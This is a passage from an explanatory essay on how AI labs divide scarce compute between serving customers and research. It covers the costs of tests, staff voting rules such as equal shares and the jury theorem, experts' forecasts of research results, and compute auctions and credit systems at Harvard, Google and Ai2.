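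A new idea can also lose to an established one because nobody has tuned it. Every recipe has settings, such as how far training moves the parameters at each step, and small models are very sensitive to them. When Lourie and colleagues tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they couldn't see a scaling law. It appeared at 64 combinations and became accurate at 256. An established recipe usually has years of tuning behind it, whereas a researcher testing a new one on a small grant may be able to try only four combinations. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a training method called SGD. Researchers long considered it much worse than another method, Adam, for transformers, until a later study found only a small gap with the right settings.

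Fixing this might take little compute. Lourie and colleagues found usable scaling laws in models with only 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on one chip. Reflection saw little signal in models below 500 million parameters. Better tuning may explain some of the difference. But Reflection was also testing training data, and Lourie and colleagues limit their advice to changes in the model itself, because loss can stop predicting what a model can do when the training data changes. A lab could probably give many more ideas a fair first test, at least when they concern model design.

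### What the chips would have earned elsewhere

Even a promising idea has to be worth more than the alternative use of its chips, which a lab with waiting customers can estimate in lost revenue. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic took in $16.29 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion serving paying customers, so each dollar spent on serving brought in about $6.80. At that average, moving $100 million of compute from customers to research would mean giving up about $680 million of revenue.

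Anthropic would still have to pay for the chips, so it would save nothing on compute. It would save something on partner fees and marketing, which were about 19% of revenue. If those costs fell in proportion to sales, the net loss would be closer to $550 million. To replace the $680 million in sales, the research would have to raise revenue by about 1.5% for a year, based on the second quarter's annual rate of $46 billion.

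In the first half of 2025, Anthropic earned $1.16 billion and spent $1.02 billion on serving. By the same calculation, moving $100 million from serving to research would then have forgone only about $114 million in sales. The sales lost per dollar moved to research rose sixfold in a year, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research.

These figures are averages, but the decision depends on the revenue from the particular chips that move. That could be much lower, because a sensible manager would take chips from the least valuable work first. Hindustan Times notes that individual users can pay Anthropic a fixed monthly subscription, so tighter limits on them would lose no revenue until some of them cancel. Anthropic might also be able to rent replacement chips. At a 50% premium, the move would then cost it $150 million, not $680 million. Such a premium is plausible, since Broadband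 Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) reported in April that the price of time on Nvidia chips had risen by about 48% in recent months.

But the marginal figure could also be higher. Many business customers pay for what they use, and Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, so it would be turning away people ready to pay. About 250 organisations spend $10 million or more a year with the company. If a few of them hit a limit and switched to a rival, Anthropic would lose their future spending too. Serving costs also include more than chips, so a dollar spent on compute alone earned more than $6.80.

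No comparable figure exists for research. Some research pays back quickly by making models cheaper to run. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through lower prices and better efficiency. Other research may pay back in five years or never. Because of the floor that Krishna Rao described at Anthropic, model development doesn't have to compete with that $6.80 for all of its compute.

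### Four trade-offs under pressure

In March 2025 OpenAI released an image generator that went viral, and it did not have enough compute to meet demand. Greg Brockman later said in a company video, covered in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*, that OpenAI took "a bunch of compute from research" to serve users. He called this "sacrificing the future for the present". He didn't say how much compute was moved or which projects lost it. OpenAI made the video to argue that it needs more compute, so Brockman had a motive to emphasise the harm. Still, this is a rare case of an executive admitting that a product took priority over research, and that he thought the trade was a bad one in the long run.

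In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, a video app that had reached the top of the iPhone's App Store soon after its launch in September 2025. The company said it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs, according to CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch* (2026). Demand was also fading, with downloads falling from about 3.3 million in November to 1.1 million by February, according to figures from the analytics firm Appfigures cited in The Indian Express' *Why OpenAI is shutting down its viral AI video app Sora*. A planned $1 billion investment from Disney was also dropped.

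OpenAI planned to use the compute and staff freed by ending Sora for tools that businesses and programmers would pay for, according to Business Today's *OpenAI kills Sora as Sam Altman bets the company on coders*. The research behind Sora continued, but OpenAI redirected the team to simulating the physical world for robotics.

Later in 2026, OpenAI planned to bring Sora back, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*. Its rivals xAI and Google had kept working on video. Closing Sora may have been a mistake, or the right choice for a spring when chips were especially short. Either way, a lab that drops a product to save compute can't resume a few months later from where it left off, because its partners and competitors have moved on.

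Google has protected research more consistently. In the interview that Mint covered, Sundar Pichai said Google Cloud is "at any given moment" giving up short-term revenue so that Google can develop frontier models. He argued that Search and Cloud both depend on those models, and that building them gives Google an early view of what its future products could do. If he is right, Cloud gets back some of what it gives up. Pichai did not say how much revenue that is, so outsiders can't judge the size of the sacrifice. Google can also afford it more easily than a company without income from a search business.

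SpaceX made the opposite choice when it rented chips to Anthropic, xAI's rival. According to the prospectus passage that Willison reproduced, the deal covers capacity at Colossus II, where xAI was training Grok 5. Once all the capacity is delivered, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, the rent is about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year.

A rental market makes the opportunity cost of research unusually easy to see. To keep those chips, xAI's researchers would have had to convince Elon Musk that their experiments were worth more than $37 billion a year. The researchers may not have needed all those chips, since xAI was expanding from 200,000 chips to 555,000 and aiming for a million. SpaceX can also give notice from early 2027, when the lease's initial periods end.

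Anthropic told prospective investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly regard it as a rival and have not been willing to provide all the computing capacity it needs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. The cloud companies' decisions about whom to supply in effect also limit which research Anthropic can run.

### The pull towards the next flagship

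Andrew Dai described how researchers at Google learned to propose short-term work that might go into the next Gemini. The way labs test ideas also pushes researchers towards such work. They can compare a change to the flagship model's recipe with an existing baseline, across a series of model sizes already tested, and get a numerical result. Reflection, for example, checked its scaling on collections of code and web text. A method that helped a model read a photograph of a board game, which was Dai's interest, might not lower the loss on such text, and would then look like a failure or, at best, noise.

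Dai told Bloomberg, in an article carried by the Los Angeles Times, that the top labs all feel they must build the best coding model because none wants to come second in the race to human-level AI. Coding products also sell, which gives labs another reason to prioritise them. Former employees said that until a few years ago, Google's models were small enough for a researcher to run a meaningful project without much compute. As models grew, researchers needed more compute to show that an idea mattered, so they depended more on a leader's support.

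OpenAI's work on reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, met resistance inside the company because the existing method, pre-training followed by post-training, already worked. Chen told Latent Space that people there had asked, "Why do something when you have a machine that works?" Chen credited Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, another senior scientist at OpenAI, with the conviction to push ahead, and said it still took a lot of steering to persuade the company. The work led to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and others in the industry later took up the approach.

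This story supports both sides of the argument about who should choose. Leaders who could concentrate compute backed an unpopular idea that worked, and a staff vote might have rejected it. But the idea also needed champions at the very top. Chen said anyone at OpenAI could change the roadmap with "cold hard evidence", and that many ideas had got onto it this way. For an idea like recipe B, though, the evidence appears only after a large test, which the researcher can't get without that evidence.

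### Concentrating compute or spreading it

Brockman has argued for concentrating compute on competitive grounds. In remarks covered by Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, he suggested that if the leading labs' models keep improving quickly and roughly in step, the lab with the most compute will win. On that view, a lab that spreads its chips across side projects loses its advantage. Brockman would have found it hard to argue otherwise, because OpenAI had raised $122 billion that year, much of it for compute.

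Gundlach and colleagues provide better support, estimating how much less compute researchers needed in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the improvement they could account for came from two changes whose benefits grow with compute: the move from LSTMs to transformers, and a better balance between model size and training data. A lab that split its compute into hundreds of small projects would have seen little of either gain. Much of this is extrapolated from very small models, and the exact percentage could change.

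The same finding can support spreading compute more widely. If the best ideas show their value only at scale, a lab that reserves its large tests for established methods will miss them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cautions that labs, which have been increasing their compute for years, may have found methods that suit large scale because they were looking for such methods. The historical record can't show what they would have found by looking for other kinds.

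Suppose, in the example of the two recipes, that a lab plans to train its flagship with recipe A at C = 10,000. It could instead use 15% of that compute to test five unproven ideas at C = 100 and one of them again at C = 1,000. If none of the ideas improves on A, the flagship's avoidable error is 1.6% higher than if the lab had skipped the tests. If one of them turns out to be B and the lab switches to it, the error is 16% lower. The tests are worth running if the chance of finding an idea as good as B is better than about one in eleven.

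Someone who favours concentration can accept this calculation but reply that most ideas fail, so the real chance is far below one in eleven, and that a rival could release a better model while the lab is testing. Someone who wants more exploration can reply that 1.6% is a small amount to give up for insurance. Chen seems to have had some sympathy with this second view. He told Core Memory that more of OpenAI's compute went to exploration than to training the final model, though he meant exploration on a roadmap that he and Pachocki had ranked.

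Researchers who lose the argument can sometimes take an idea elsewhere. Antonoglou and his co-founder, Misha Laskin, believed that reinforcement learning was the next frontier but weren't sure that Google would pursue it. Their company, Reflection, trained Beam with reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 chips. Anna Goldie's start-up raised $335 million, and she said it has about as much compute as Google had offered her to stay. Start-ups like these limit the harm to the field when a lab wrongly rejects an idea. But only people who can raise hundreds of millions of dollars can take this route, and investors have their own preferences about which ideas will make money.

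The disagreement about concentration is about how often a lab rejects an idea like recipe B. This can't be learned from the lab's ordinary records, because they include results only for ideas it funded, even if it later abandoned them. To find out how many good ideas it is missing, a lab would have to give compute to some of its rejected proposals, perhaps chosen at random.

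## Why do labs not put these choices to a vote?

A lab could let its own researchers vote on which unproven ideas get its research compute. They know the work, they are few enough to poll in an afternoon, and the lab could try this without any change in the law. Such a vote would be a good test case for direct democracy, in which eligible people vote on decisions themselves rather than through representatives.

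IBM has let employees allocate company money. In spring 2012 it gave 500 of them $100 each to divide among colleagues' projects, according to Michael Muller of IBM Research, one of the organisers, in an interview on the website of the crowdfunding body UKCFA. A later version let each employee direct up to $2,000 from a $300,000 fund, and IBM went ahead with any project that gathered $25,000, according to Fortune's *How IBM bypasses bureaucratic purgatory* (2013). In an IBM trial that Feldmann, Gimpel and colleagues analysed, hundreds of employees proposed dozens of ideas and funded ten. Staff can therefore divide a corporate budget, but a $25,000 project took only about 8% of IBM's fund, while one training run can take a large part of a lab's research compute.

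### A large run against six small projects

David Luan, who led engineering at OpenAI and later co-led the research group Google Brain, thinks Google lost its lead in language models because it divided computing power equally among researchers. In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he described how Brain gave its researchers credits to spend on chips. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to go without. Luan believes Google would have beaten OpenAI if it had given one researcher, Noam Shazeer, half of its TPU chips.

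Luan was describing a contest that his own side won, and a system of credits differs from a vote. But a vote that gives everyone an equal claim on the chips has the same problem. The loose culture he criticised, in which a few friends wrote a paper together, had also produced the transformer, so equal shares may be better for inventing things than for scaling them.

The way a lab counts votes can change which projects get compute, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 researchers have 100 units of compute to allocate. Sixty of them approve only a large training run, which needs 90 units. The other 40 approve all six small projects, which need 15 units each, but not the large run.

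Many cities use participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of the public budget. Most of these cities fund projects in order of approvals, skipping any they can no longer afford. If a lab used this rule, the large run would be funded first, with 60 approvals, and would take 90 units of compute. The remaining 10 units would not be enough for a small project, so 40 researchers would get nothing.

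Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, in *The Method of Equal Shares for Participatory Budgeting*, proposed a rule that protects minorities better. It works as follows:

1. Divide the budget equally among the voters.
2. Rule out any project whose supporters can't cover its cost from what they have left.
3. Fund the remaining project with the most supporters, and split its cost among them as equally as possible. A supporter who has run out of budget no longer counts, and one who can't pay a full part counts as a fraction.
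4. Repeat until the supporters of every remaining project are too short of budget to buy it.

Here each researcher starts with one unit. The run's 60 supporters have 60 units between them, which isn't enough to fund it. The other 40 researchers have 40 units. Each contributes 0.375 units to one small project and 0.375 to another, which leaves the group with 10 units, too few for a third. The method stops there, with two small projects funded and 70 units unspent.

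This method often leaves much of the budget unspent. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (Papasotiropoulos, Pishbin and colleagues, 2024) found that it used only 45% of the budget on average in real participatory budgeting elections. Organisers therefore add a rule for spending the remainder. If the lab allocates its remaining 70 units by number of approvals, the run comes first but needs more than 70, so 60 units go to the other four small projects, giving the minority everything it wanted and the majority nothing.

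The standard way to finish, described in *Completion of the Method of Equal Shares*, is to rerun the method with larger and larger imaginary shares, stopping just before the projects would exceed the real budget. With 1.49 units each, the 40 researchers can fund three small projects. With 1.5 they can fund four, but the other 60 can also fund the run, which would bring the total to 150 units and exceed the budget. So the lab stops at three small projects. If it then allocates the remaining 55 units by approvals, it ends up with the same six small projects as before.

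Papasotiropoulos and colleagues also describe a version that can fund part of a project. Under it, supporters of the run would spend their 60 units on two thirds of the run, and the others would spend their 40 on small projects.

| Voting rule | What the lab funds | Units used | Researchers who get something they approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most approvals | The large run | 90 | 60 |
| Equal shares alone | Two small projects | 30 | 40 |
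| Equal shares, then most approvals | All six small projects | 90 | 40 |
| Equal shares with partial funding | Two thirds of the run, two small projects and part of a third | 100 | 100 |

The researchers' opinions are the same in every row, so the voting rule determines which project wins. If executives choose the rule after they see which projects are on the ballot, they keep most of their power.

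The rule also affects how people vote. Suppose the 60 supporters of the run think the small projects are worthwhile too, and approve them. Each small project now has 100 approvals. Under the most-approvals rule, the lab funds all six and has no room for the run, so the 60 would have done better to approve only the run.

Something close to this example has happened with public money. In Helenka, a district of the Polish city of Zabrze, 403 residents voted for a $310,000 sports facility and 11 voted for a $6,000 plant sculpture, with a budget of $310,000. Papasotiropoulos and colleagues calculated that the method of equal shares would have bought the sculpture, leaving 97% of the voters with nothing. They call this the Helenka paradox. It arises because the method guarantees a like-minded group control over its proportional share of the budget, which is also what makes the method attractive.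 The method also guarantees that a project costing 5% of the budget will win if 5% of voters support it and nothing else. A run that costs 90% of the budget needs support from 90% of the voters to be sure of winning.

There are ways to avoid this, but each has a drawback. The lab could hold a runoff between the equal-shares result and the most-approvals result. In the example, the large run would win the runoff by 60 to 40, and the minority would lose its protection. The lab could also cap the share of the budget that one project can take. Papasotiropoulos and colleagues saw no obvious paradoxes in elections where no project took more than 30% of the budget. But a cap at that level would exclude a flagship training run from the vote.

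Cities can also save unspent money for next year, but a lab can't save unused chip-hours. It could let customers use the 70 units now and promise researchers 70 extra units next time. The run's supporters would then hold 102 of the 170 units, enough for the run, but the lab would have to take the extra 70 back from its customers.

The best reply to the indivisibility objection, I think many engineers would agree, is that a training run isn't really like a sports hall.

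A lab can train a smaller model with 60 units instead of 90 if it chooses the size before training starts. For recipe A in the earlier example, that would leave the avoidable error about 4% higher. Staff could also vote on the mid-sized tests that come before a flagship run, since these use little enough compute to fit under a cap. But a lab in close competition may not be willing to accept the higher error of a smaller model.

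### Could a ballot work in practice?

Some decisions can't wait for a vote. Anthropic's teams meet daily to allocate compute, and a crashed training run may need chips within hours. But staff could vote on priorities and leave the daily queue to managers. OpenAI's leaders used to rank projects every one to two months, which would leave enough time for a ballot. Mark Chen also told Latent Space that a lab's high-level research roadmap should be stable, with only the sequence, resources and details changing.

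A long run creates a different timing problem. The final GPT-4.5 run took months, so staff voting monthly could have withdrawn their support more than once before it finished. A lab could protect an approved run from later votes unless the run missed a target that everyone knew at the start.

Voters also need time to learn what they are voting on. If 1,000 researchers each spent eight minutes on every one of the 300 projects on OpenAI's old list, each round would take every researcher a 40-hour week, or about 20 years of work in total. With a round every one to two months, voting would take 12% to 24% of everyone's time. The lab could cut this to four hours per researcher by giving each one 30 projects at random, and every project would still get 100 votes.

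Secrecy is a harder problem. Voters need to see unpublished results to judge a project properly, and any of the 1,000 might join a rival next month. The lab could circulate summaries that give the estimated gain without the method, but whoever writes the summaries can slant them. OpenAI's research leaders probably relied on summaries too, but they could demand the underlying data when a summary looked wrong.

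Staff may also vote out of self-interest. In the example of the large run, the 60 supporters might be the 60 people who work on it, in which case their votes would reflect the size of the team, not the merit of the run. Executives control hiring, so they could sway future votes by adding people to the teams they favour.

Leaders have favourites as well, and Google has reportedly offered compute to researchers it wanted to keep. A vote at least makes the favouritism easier to see. The lab could bar people from voting on their own team's projects, although teams might then trade votes. Unlike the most-approvals rule, a proportional rule also limits how much a large team can take, because a team with 60% of the voters can't spend more than 60% of the budget by itself.

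The legal objection to a vote is that executives and directors have to answer for what the company does. US corporate law generally puts the board in charge of a company's business, and directors and officers owe duties to the company and its shareholders. Shareholders can replace the directors, and the directors can dismiss the chief executive. Nobody can dismiss several hundred researchers for voting for the wrong training run, and each of them can blame the others if the run fails or produces a dangerous model.

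The law doesn't require a chief executive to choose every experiment. Companies routinely delegate spending decisions, and IBM's managers delegated some to a staff vote. A board could let researchers allocate part of the research compute, keep a veto for safety or legal reasons, and require executives to explain each veto in writing. Courts also rarely punish directors for an honest business decision that turns out badly, which lowers executives' legal risk from a poor choice of project. The legal case against a binding vote is much stronger when the vote is on whether to release a model or sign a $100 billion contract.

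### Would a majority choose better?

Even a practical voting system would be a bad idea if it chose worse projects. The main mathematical argument that it would choose better ones is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. Suppose a group must choose between two options, one of which is correct. Also suppose that each voter has the same chance of being right, above 50%, and that voters' errors are independent. The theorem shows that as the group grows, the chance that the majority is right rises towards 100%.

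If each voter is right 55% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 63% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 84%, because individual errors tend to cancel out. The theorem also implies that if each voter is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 16% of the time, which is much worse than any single voter.

The weak point in the case for voting is the assumption that researchers' errors are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that secret ballots don't make errors independent, because voters may have seen the same misleading evidence. Suppose the shared evidence is sound in two thirds of decisions, and each researcher is then right 65% of the time. In the other third it is misleading, and each is right 35% of the time. Each researcher is therefore right 55% of the time overall. If their errors were independent,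 a majority of 101 researchers would be right about 84% of the time. But because they share evidence, the majority is almost always right when it is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading. The majority is therefore right only about 67% of the time, and adding 10,000 more voters would not help.

Suppose the lab has a chief scientist who is right 70% of the time. A vote of the 101 researchers would be right more often than the chief scientist if the researchers' errors were independent, and less often if they shared evidence in this way. So the case for a vote depends on how similar the researchers' mistakes are, as well as how often each one is right.

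Researchers at the same lab probably make similar mistakes, because they read the same papers and see the same internal tests. In the earlier example of recipes A and B, every test the lab ran before the final run favoured A, so a staff vote would probably have rejected B as well. Hiring and promotion may make their mistakes even more alike. Chen told Latent Space that good research managers judge researchers partly by whether their intuitions match the managers' own.

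Discussion before a vote can help by spreading information that only some people have, but it does little for people who already think alike. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) reports that three different AI models made more accurate forecasts after reviewing one another's, but three copies of the same model did not.

Variety is also central to epistemic democracy, the view that one reason to let many people decide is that they tend to decide well, apart from any right they have to a say. The political theorist Hélène Landemore defended this view in her 2013 book *Democratic Reason*, arguing that a large, inclusive group brings more ways of thinking to a problem and that this variety can matter more than its members' individual ability. At a lab, her argument would favour giving votes to safety researchers, chip engineers and people who study images, as well as those who train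 the flagship language model.

New voters may know less than the existing ones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that adding less competent members can make a majority less reliable. The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people judge better than others, but denies that anyone can identify them with enough certainty to justify excluding the rest. His argument is about citizens, who can't easily leave their state. It is weaker in a company, where staff can resign and managers can watch them work. Chen said it usually becomes clear within six months to a year which researchers have the strongest trajectory.

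### How well researchers predict results

The jury theorem helps only if researchers can predict better than chance which idea will work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing ideas from published papers, removed the results, and asked experts which idea had performed better. They recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics in language AI, and took a majority vote of the five on each pair.

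The majority was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), no better than tossing a coin. Following the best expert on each topic would have given the right answer on 60%, but Wen and colleagues identified those experts from their scores on the same test, whereas a lab would have to know who they were beforehand.

The experts agreed with their own group's majority 75.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would do so about 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts towards the majority. The experts therefore seem to have shared some opinions about which ideas were good, but those opinions didn't make the majority more accurate.

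The test used only 45 pairs, so the majority's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 64%. If each expert were independently right 55% of the time, a majority of five would be right 59% of the time, which is within that range. The experts also spent only nine minutes on each pair and saw no pilot results. OpenAI's leaders probably had no more time than that for each project, though they knew much more about the work. The test gives little support for a staff vote. It also gives none for leaving the choice to executives, because Wen and colleagues didn't compare the two.

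Voters might do better if they could abstain. In *SciPredict* (2026), experts in the natural sciences predicted about 20% of experimental outcomes correctly, but their accuracy ranged from 5% on the questions they considered least predictable to 80% on those they considered most predictable. If AI researchers know their own limits equally well, a ballot that lets them skip projects or state their confidence would be more accurate than one that makes them vote on every project.

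AI systems may soon be better advisers than either group. Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 past comparisons, and it was right 64.4% of the time on the same 45 pairs. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that choose which of an AI research agent's proposed solutions to run. These systems raised the agent's average score from 0.684 to 0.711, or to 0.729 when they could also run small pilot experiments.

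The newest models can also design experiments well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 24 human experts and 20 AI models eight research problems, with a limit of 40 chip-hours per attempt. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem. The uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times, and problems that fit on one chip don't show whether a model could choose well between flagship runs. But a lab that wants better predictions may now gain more by asking a model than by polling another hundred researchers.

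### What staff could vote on

These results count mainly against votes on single projects, where staff would have to predict which method will work. If staff voted instead on broad shares of research compute, such as how much should go to exploratory work that may not produce results for five years, they would still need forecasts, but they would also have to decide how much risk the lab should take and how long it should wait. Two well-informed people can disagree about risk and waiting time without either making a mistake.

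The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a related criticism of Landemore by Russell Muirhead, who doubts that political decisions have a correct answer for a crowd to find. If he is right, neither the jury theorem's argument for a vote nor a chief scientist's record of picking good experiments can settle who should make choices about values. A vote would then have to be justified as fair to the people whose work and future the choice affects.

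Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for the wider public in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. They consider the technical details of a model's design too specialised for most people to decide directly, but think the public can have preferences about the resulting properties, such as how explainable a system is or how much it harms the environment. They also want a democratic process to decide how much weight each group's preferences get.

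For numerical targets, they suggest using the median vote, which is the middle one when the votes are put in order. Suppose five researchers want exploratory work to get 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 60% of research compute. The median is 20% and the average is 27%. If the last researcher exaggerates and asks for 100%, the average rises to 35% but the median stays at 20%. This works for a single share, but if researchers vote on several, the medians may not add up to 100% and the lab would need another rule to adjust them.

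Staff could also vote on who decides, as in a representative democracy. They might elect a research head for two years, or choose some members of an allocation committee. Judging a few people on their past decisions is much less work than judging 300 proposals, and the people elected could see confidential results and act quickly. But a research head who wants to be re-elected would have a reason to please the largest team, and someone willing to back an unpopular idea, as Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever did with reasoning, might not win.

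Any staff vote also leaves out customers and the public. Researchers chose to work at their lab and often own shares in it, so they may be more willing than other people to accept the risks of moving fast.

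## How has scarce machine time been shared without executives choosing?

Scientists competed for machine time long before AI labs existed, and the people who ran the machines tried many ways of dividing it without a staff vote or a boss picking projects. Some gave users credits to bid with. Observatories and supercomputer centres ask experts to rank proposals, and governments have begun to pay for AI compute and allocate it under published rules. A flagship training run is the hardest case for any of these systems, because that single job may need most of the machine for months.

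### Auctions of computer time

In the 1960s Ivan Sutherland, a computer scientist at Harvard, auctioned time on the university's PDP-1, a computer that people used one at a time. He published an account of the scheme in 1968. According to *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control* (Ygge and Akkermans, 2011), he gave users different amounts of make-believe money based on the importance of their projects, and over time they learned how to bid. Users got their money back once their slot had passed, so nobody ran out for good or had to rush to spend a monthly budget before it expired.

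Every job in Sutherland's auction used the entire PDP-1, so jobs that needed a whole machine posed no problem. But bidders were buying small amounts of time, such as an hour. To train a flagship model this way, a team would have to win nearly every slot for three months.

Whoever set each project's budget had already decided much of how machine time would be shared. Bidding still helped, because people's needs change from week to week. *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* explains that no fixed set of shares suits every week, and that users who can name their own share will always ask for the largest. But a high bid uses up money that the bidder might want for something else. A student with a small budget could outbid a professor on a night when the professor had nothing urgent to run.

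In *Allocation of SUMEX Computer Resources*, Levinthal (1974) proposed priority classes instead of a currency for a shared research computer at Stanford. The top class would contain projects central to the computer's purpose, at first few enough that the machine could handle them. This is simpler than an auction, but somebody has to decide which projects are central, and at an AI lab that would probably still be the executives.

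Google tried a much larger auction in 2009, for ordinary processors, memory and disk space in its data centres. Stokely, Winget and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters*, whose paper first came out at the time of the experiment, describe six auctions over several months with about 100 bidders. Engineering teams received "budget dollars" and could trade with each other or with the company. Each auction worked like this:

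1. Google set a starting price for each resource in each cluster of machines, with higher prices in crowded clusters. One formula it used started the most crowded at about 2.7 times cost and the least crowded at about 0.4 times.
2. Each team listed the bundles it would accept, such as a certain amount of processing, memory and disk in any of several places, and the most it would pay.
3. Software added up what the teams wanted at the current prices, and raised the price of anything they wanted too much of.
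4. The software repeated this until demand no longer exceeded supply. Everyone who bought a given resource paid the same price per unit.

Some large teams sold their space in crowded clusters and moved to emptier ones. Others paid a large premium to stay, because moving would have required re-engineering their software. Google's managers didn't need to know which teams could move easily, since the teams could work that out from the prices. Bidders also got better at predicting prices. Over the last three auctions, the typical gap between a winning bid and the final price fell from 0.9% to 0.1%, although the share of trades that went through ranged from 50% to 88%.

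Some teams profited from price differences between successive auctions. Google responded by redesigning its internal budgeting to discourage hoarding and inflated requests.

The experiment is good evidence that prices can move work to where there is spare capacity, but much weaker evidence that they can pick the best research. The teams already knew what they wanted to run, and there was no comparison group. Stokely and colleagues also don't explain how Google initially divided the budget dollars, which is what people in a research lab would mostly argue about.

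Teams bidding for compute at Google got the full bundle they bid for or nothing. That suits a training run, which a lab may not want at half size, but a large bundle is hard to win. In the voting example, 60 of the lab's 100 researchers want a run that needs 90 of the 100 units of compute, and the other 40 want small projects of 15 units each. Suppose each researcher gets one credit and can pool it with others.

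The run's 60 supporters can pay at most 0.67 credits per unit for the 90 units it needs. At that price, the other 40 participants can afford 60 units, so total demand is 150 units of compute when only 100 are available. The price then rises above what the run's supporters can pay, and the run drops out. If its opponents put all their credits behind one small project, the run needs 86 supporters to outbid them.

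The 60 could buy the run in the fifth round if they saved all their credits for the first four while the other 40 spent all of theirs. A lab racing its competitors might not wait that long. Its managers could instead give the run's leader extra credits, but then they would in effect have chosen the run themselves.

### Google Brain's credits

Google Brain used a market to allocate chips for AI research. Each researcher received credits to buy chips, and prices rose and fell with demand. The Los Angeles Times reported that Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie, who both later left Google, compared it to the stock market. Some researchers pooled their credits, or used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. Goldie called this "a powerful way that you could bond together and make something happen".

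David Luan complained that a giant job meant persuading 19 or 20 colleagues to stop working. That is compatible with Goldie's memory, because borrowing machine time from a few friends is much easier than asking 20 people to give up their own work for an idea they may not believe in. Bigger models required more of this persuasion.

Luan told Latent Space that a research leader should manage projects like a portfolio, persuading people to work on a few good ideas, giving more resources to the ones that start to work and ending the others. In a credit market, nobody does this. If a project starts to look promising, its researchers have only their own credits until others choose to join them.

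Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, "somewhat" agreed with Luan's criticism when an interviewer from Latent Space raised it. Dean said he had written a one-page memo arguing that "we were being stupid by fragmenting our resources". Brain, other parts of Google Research, and DeepMind all had their own large-model projects. He proposed a single effort to train one model that could handle text, images and other kinds of data, and this became Gemini.

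But the credit market doesn't fully explain the fragmentation Dean described. Brain and DeepMind were separate organisations with separate leaders, and would have remained so even if Brain had abolished credits. Dean was as worried about dividing the best people as the chips.

In April 2023 Google merged Brain into DeepMind under Demis Hassabis. Sundar Pichai said the combined team would be "backed by the computational resources of Google" (Alba and Love, 2023). A year later, Pichai wrote in *Building for our AI future* that Google had also combined its machine-learning infrastructure teams, partly to allow "smarter compute allocation".

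It is less clear what became of the credits. Google still keeps a pool of compute for individual researchers, but neither Dai nor Goldie told the reporters whether people bid for it. The people in charge of Gemini, rather than the market, now control most of the compute.

Google's models improved greatly after the merger. This fits Luan's view, but Google also spent far more on chips in those years and put its best researchers on one project, so it is unclear how much ending the market contributed. Even under central control, Noam Shazeer, the researcher to whom Luan would have given half the chips, lost compute to another project and left. Tech Brew reported that Dean also left, in August 2026, to start a company.

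### Why these markets rarely last

Computer scientists have proposed compute markets every few years since the 1960s, but few organisations have kept one. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues favour markets, and in *Why Markets Could (But Don’t Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* they blame practical problems more than the theory. Users have to predict how much machine time a job will take and then put a price on it, and few people know what four hours of processing is worth to them a week before a conference deadline.

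Invented currencies also cause problems. Heavy users run out of credits, cautious users hoard them, and each newcomer's starting credits push prices up. Shneidman and colleagues wonder whether researchers should pay in real money instead. That could work between universities, but a company's researchers would be spending their employer's money, so somebody would still have to decide how much each of them got.

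They also think a market makes people face the awkward question of what the machine is for. An organisation might want the most valuable work overall, or to protect small experiments or newcomers, and each aim calls for different rules. A lab's executives can leave the aim vague while they decide case by case, but not if they have to write down how many credits a safety researcher gets compared with someone working on the flagship model.

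### Time budgets at Ai2

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that builds open models, faced much the same shortage as the frontier labs on a smaller scale. According to *Ai2의 GPU 인프라 개선 사례* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for AI programmers, about 150 Ai2 researchers share thousands of GPUs and request two or three times the available capacity. Ai2 used to rank jobs by priority. Its *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* (October 2026) describes the system that replaced that ranking.

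Each project now has a budget of GPU time, and software divides the chips among teams roughly according to their budgets. Each job is guaranteed a minimum running time, after which the software can stop it to make room for someone else's.

In a 30-day trial, teams got 98% of the machine time Ai2 had promised them, and the worst-served of 15 allocations got 90%. The chips were busy 98% of the time both before and after the change, so the improvement came from running jobs in a better order rather than from using idle machines. Researchers had sometimes waited two hours to check a program for errors, but after the change nine in ten of these jobs started within 30 seconds.

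The system left some users worse off. People who work interactively on a GPU now have at most eight hours before someone can interrupt them. Large jobs can wait longer because they need chips that are close together, and the free ones may be scattered around the cluster. Ai2 was still investigating this problem, which a frontier lab would have to solve before relying on such a system for its biggest runs.

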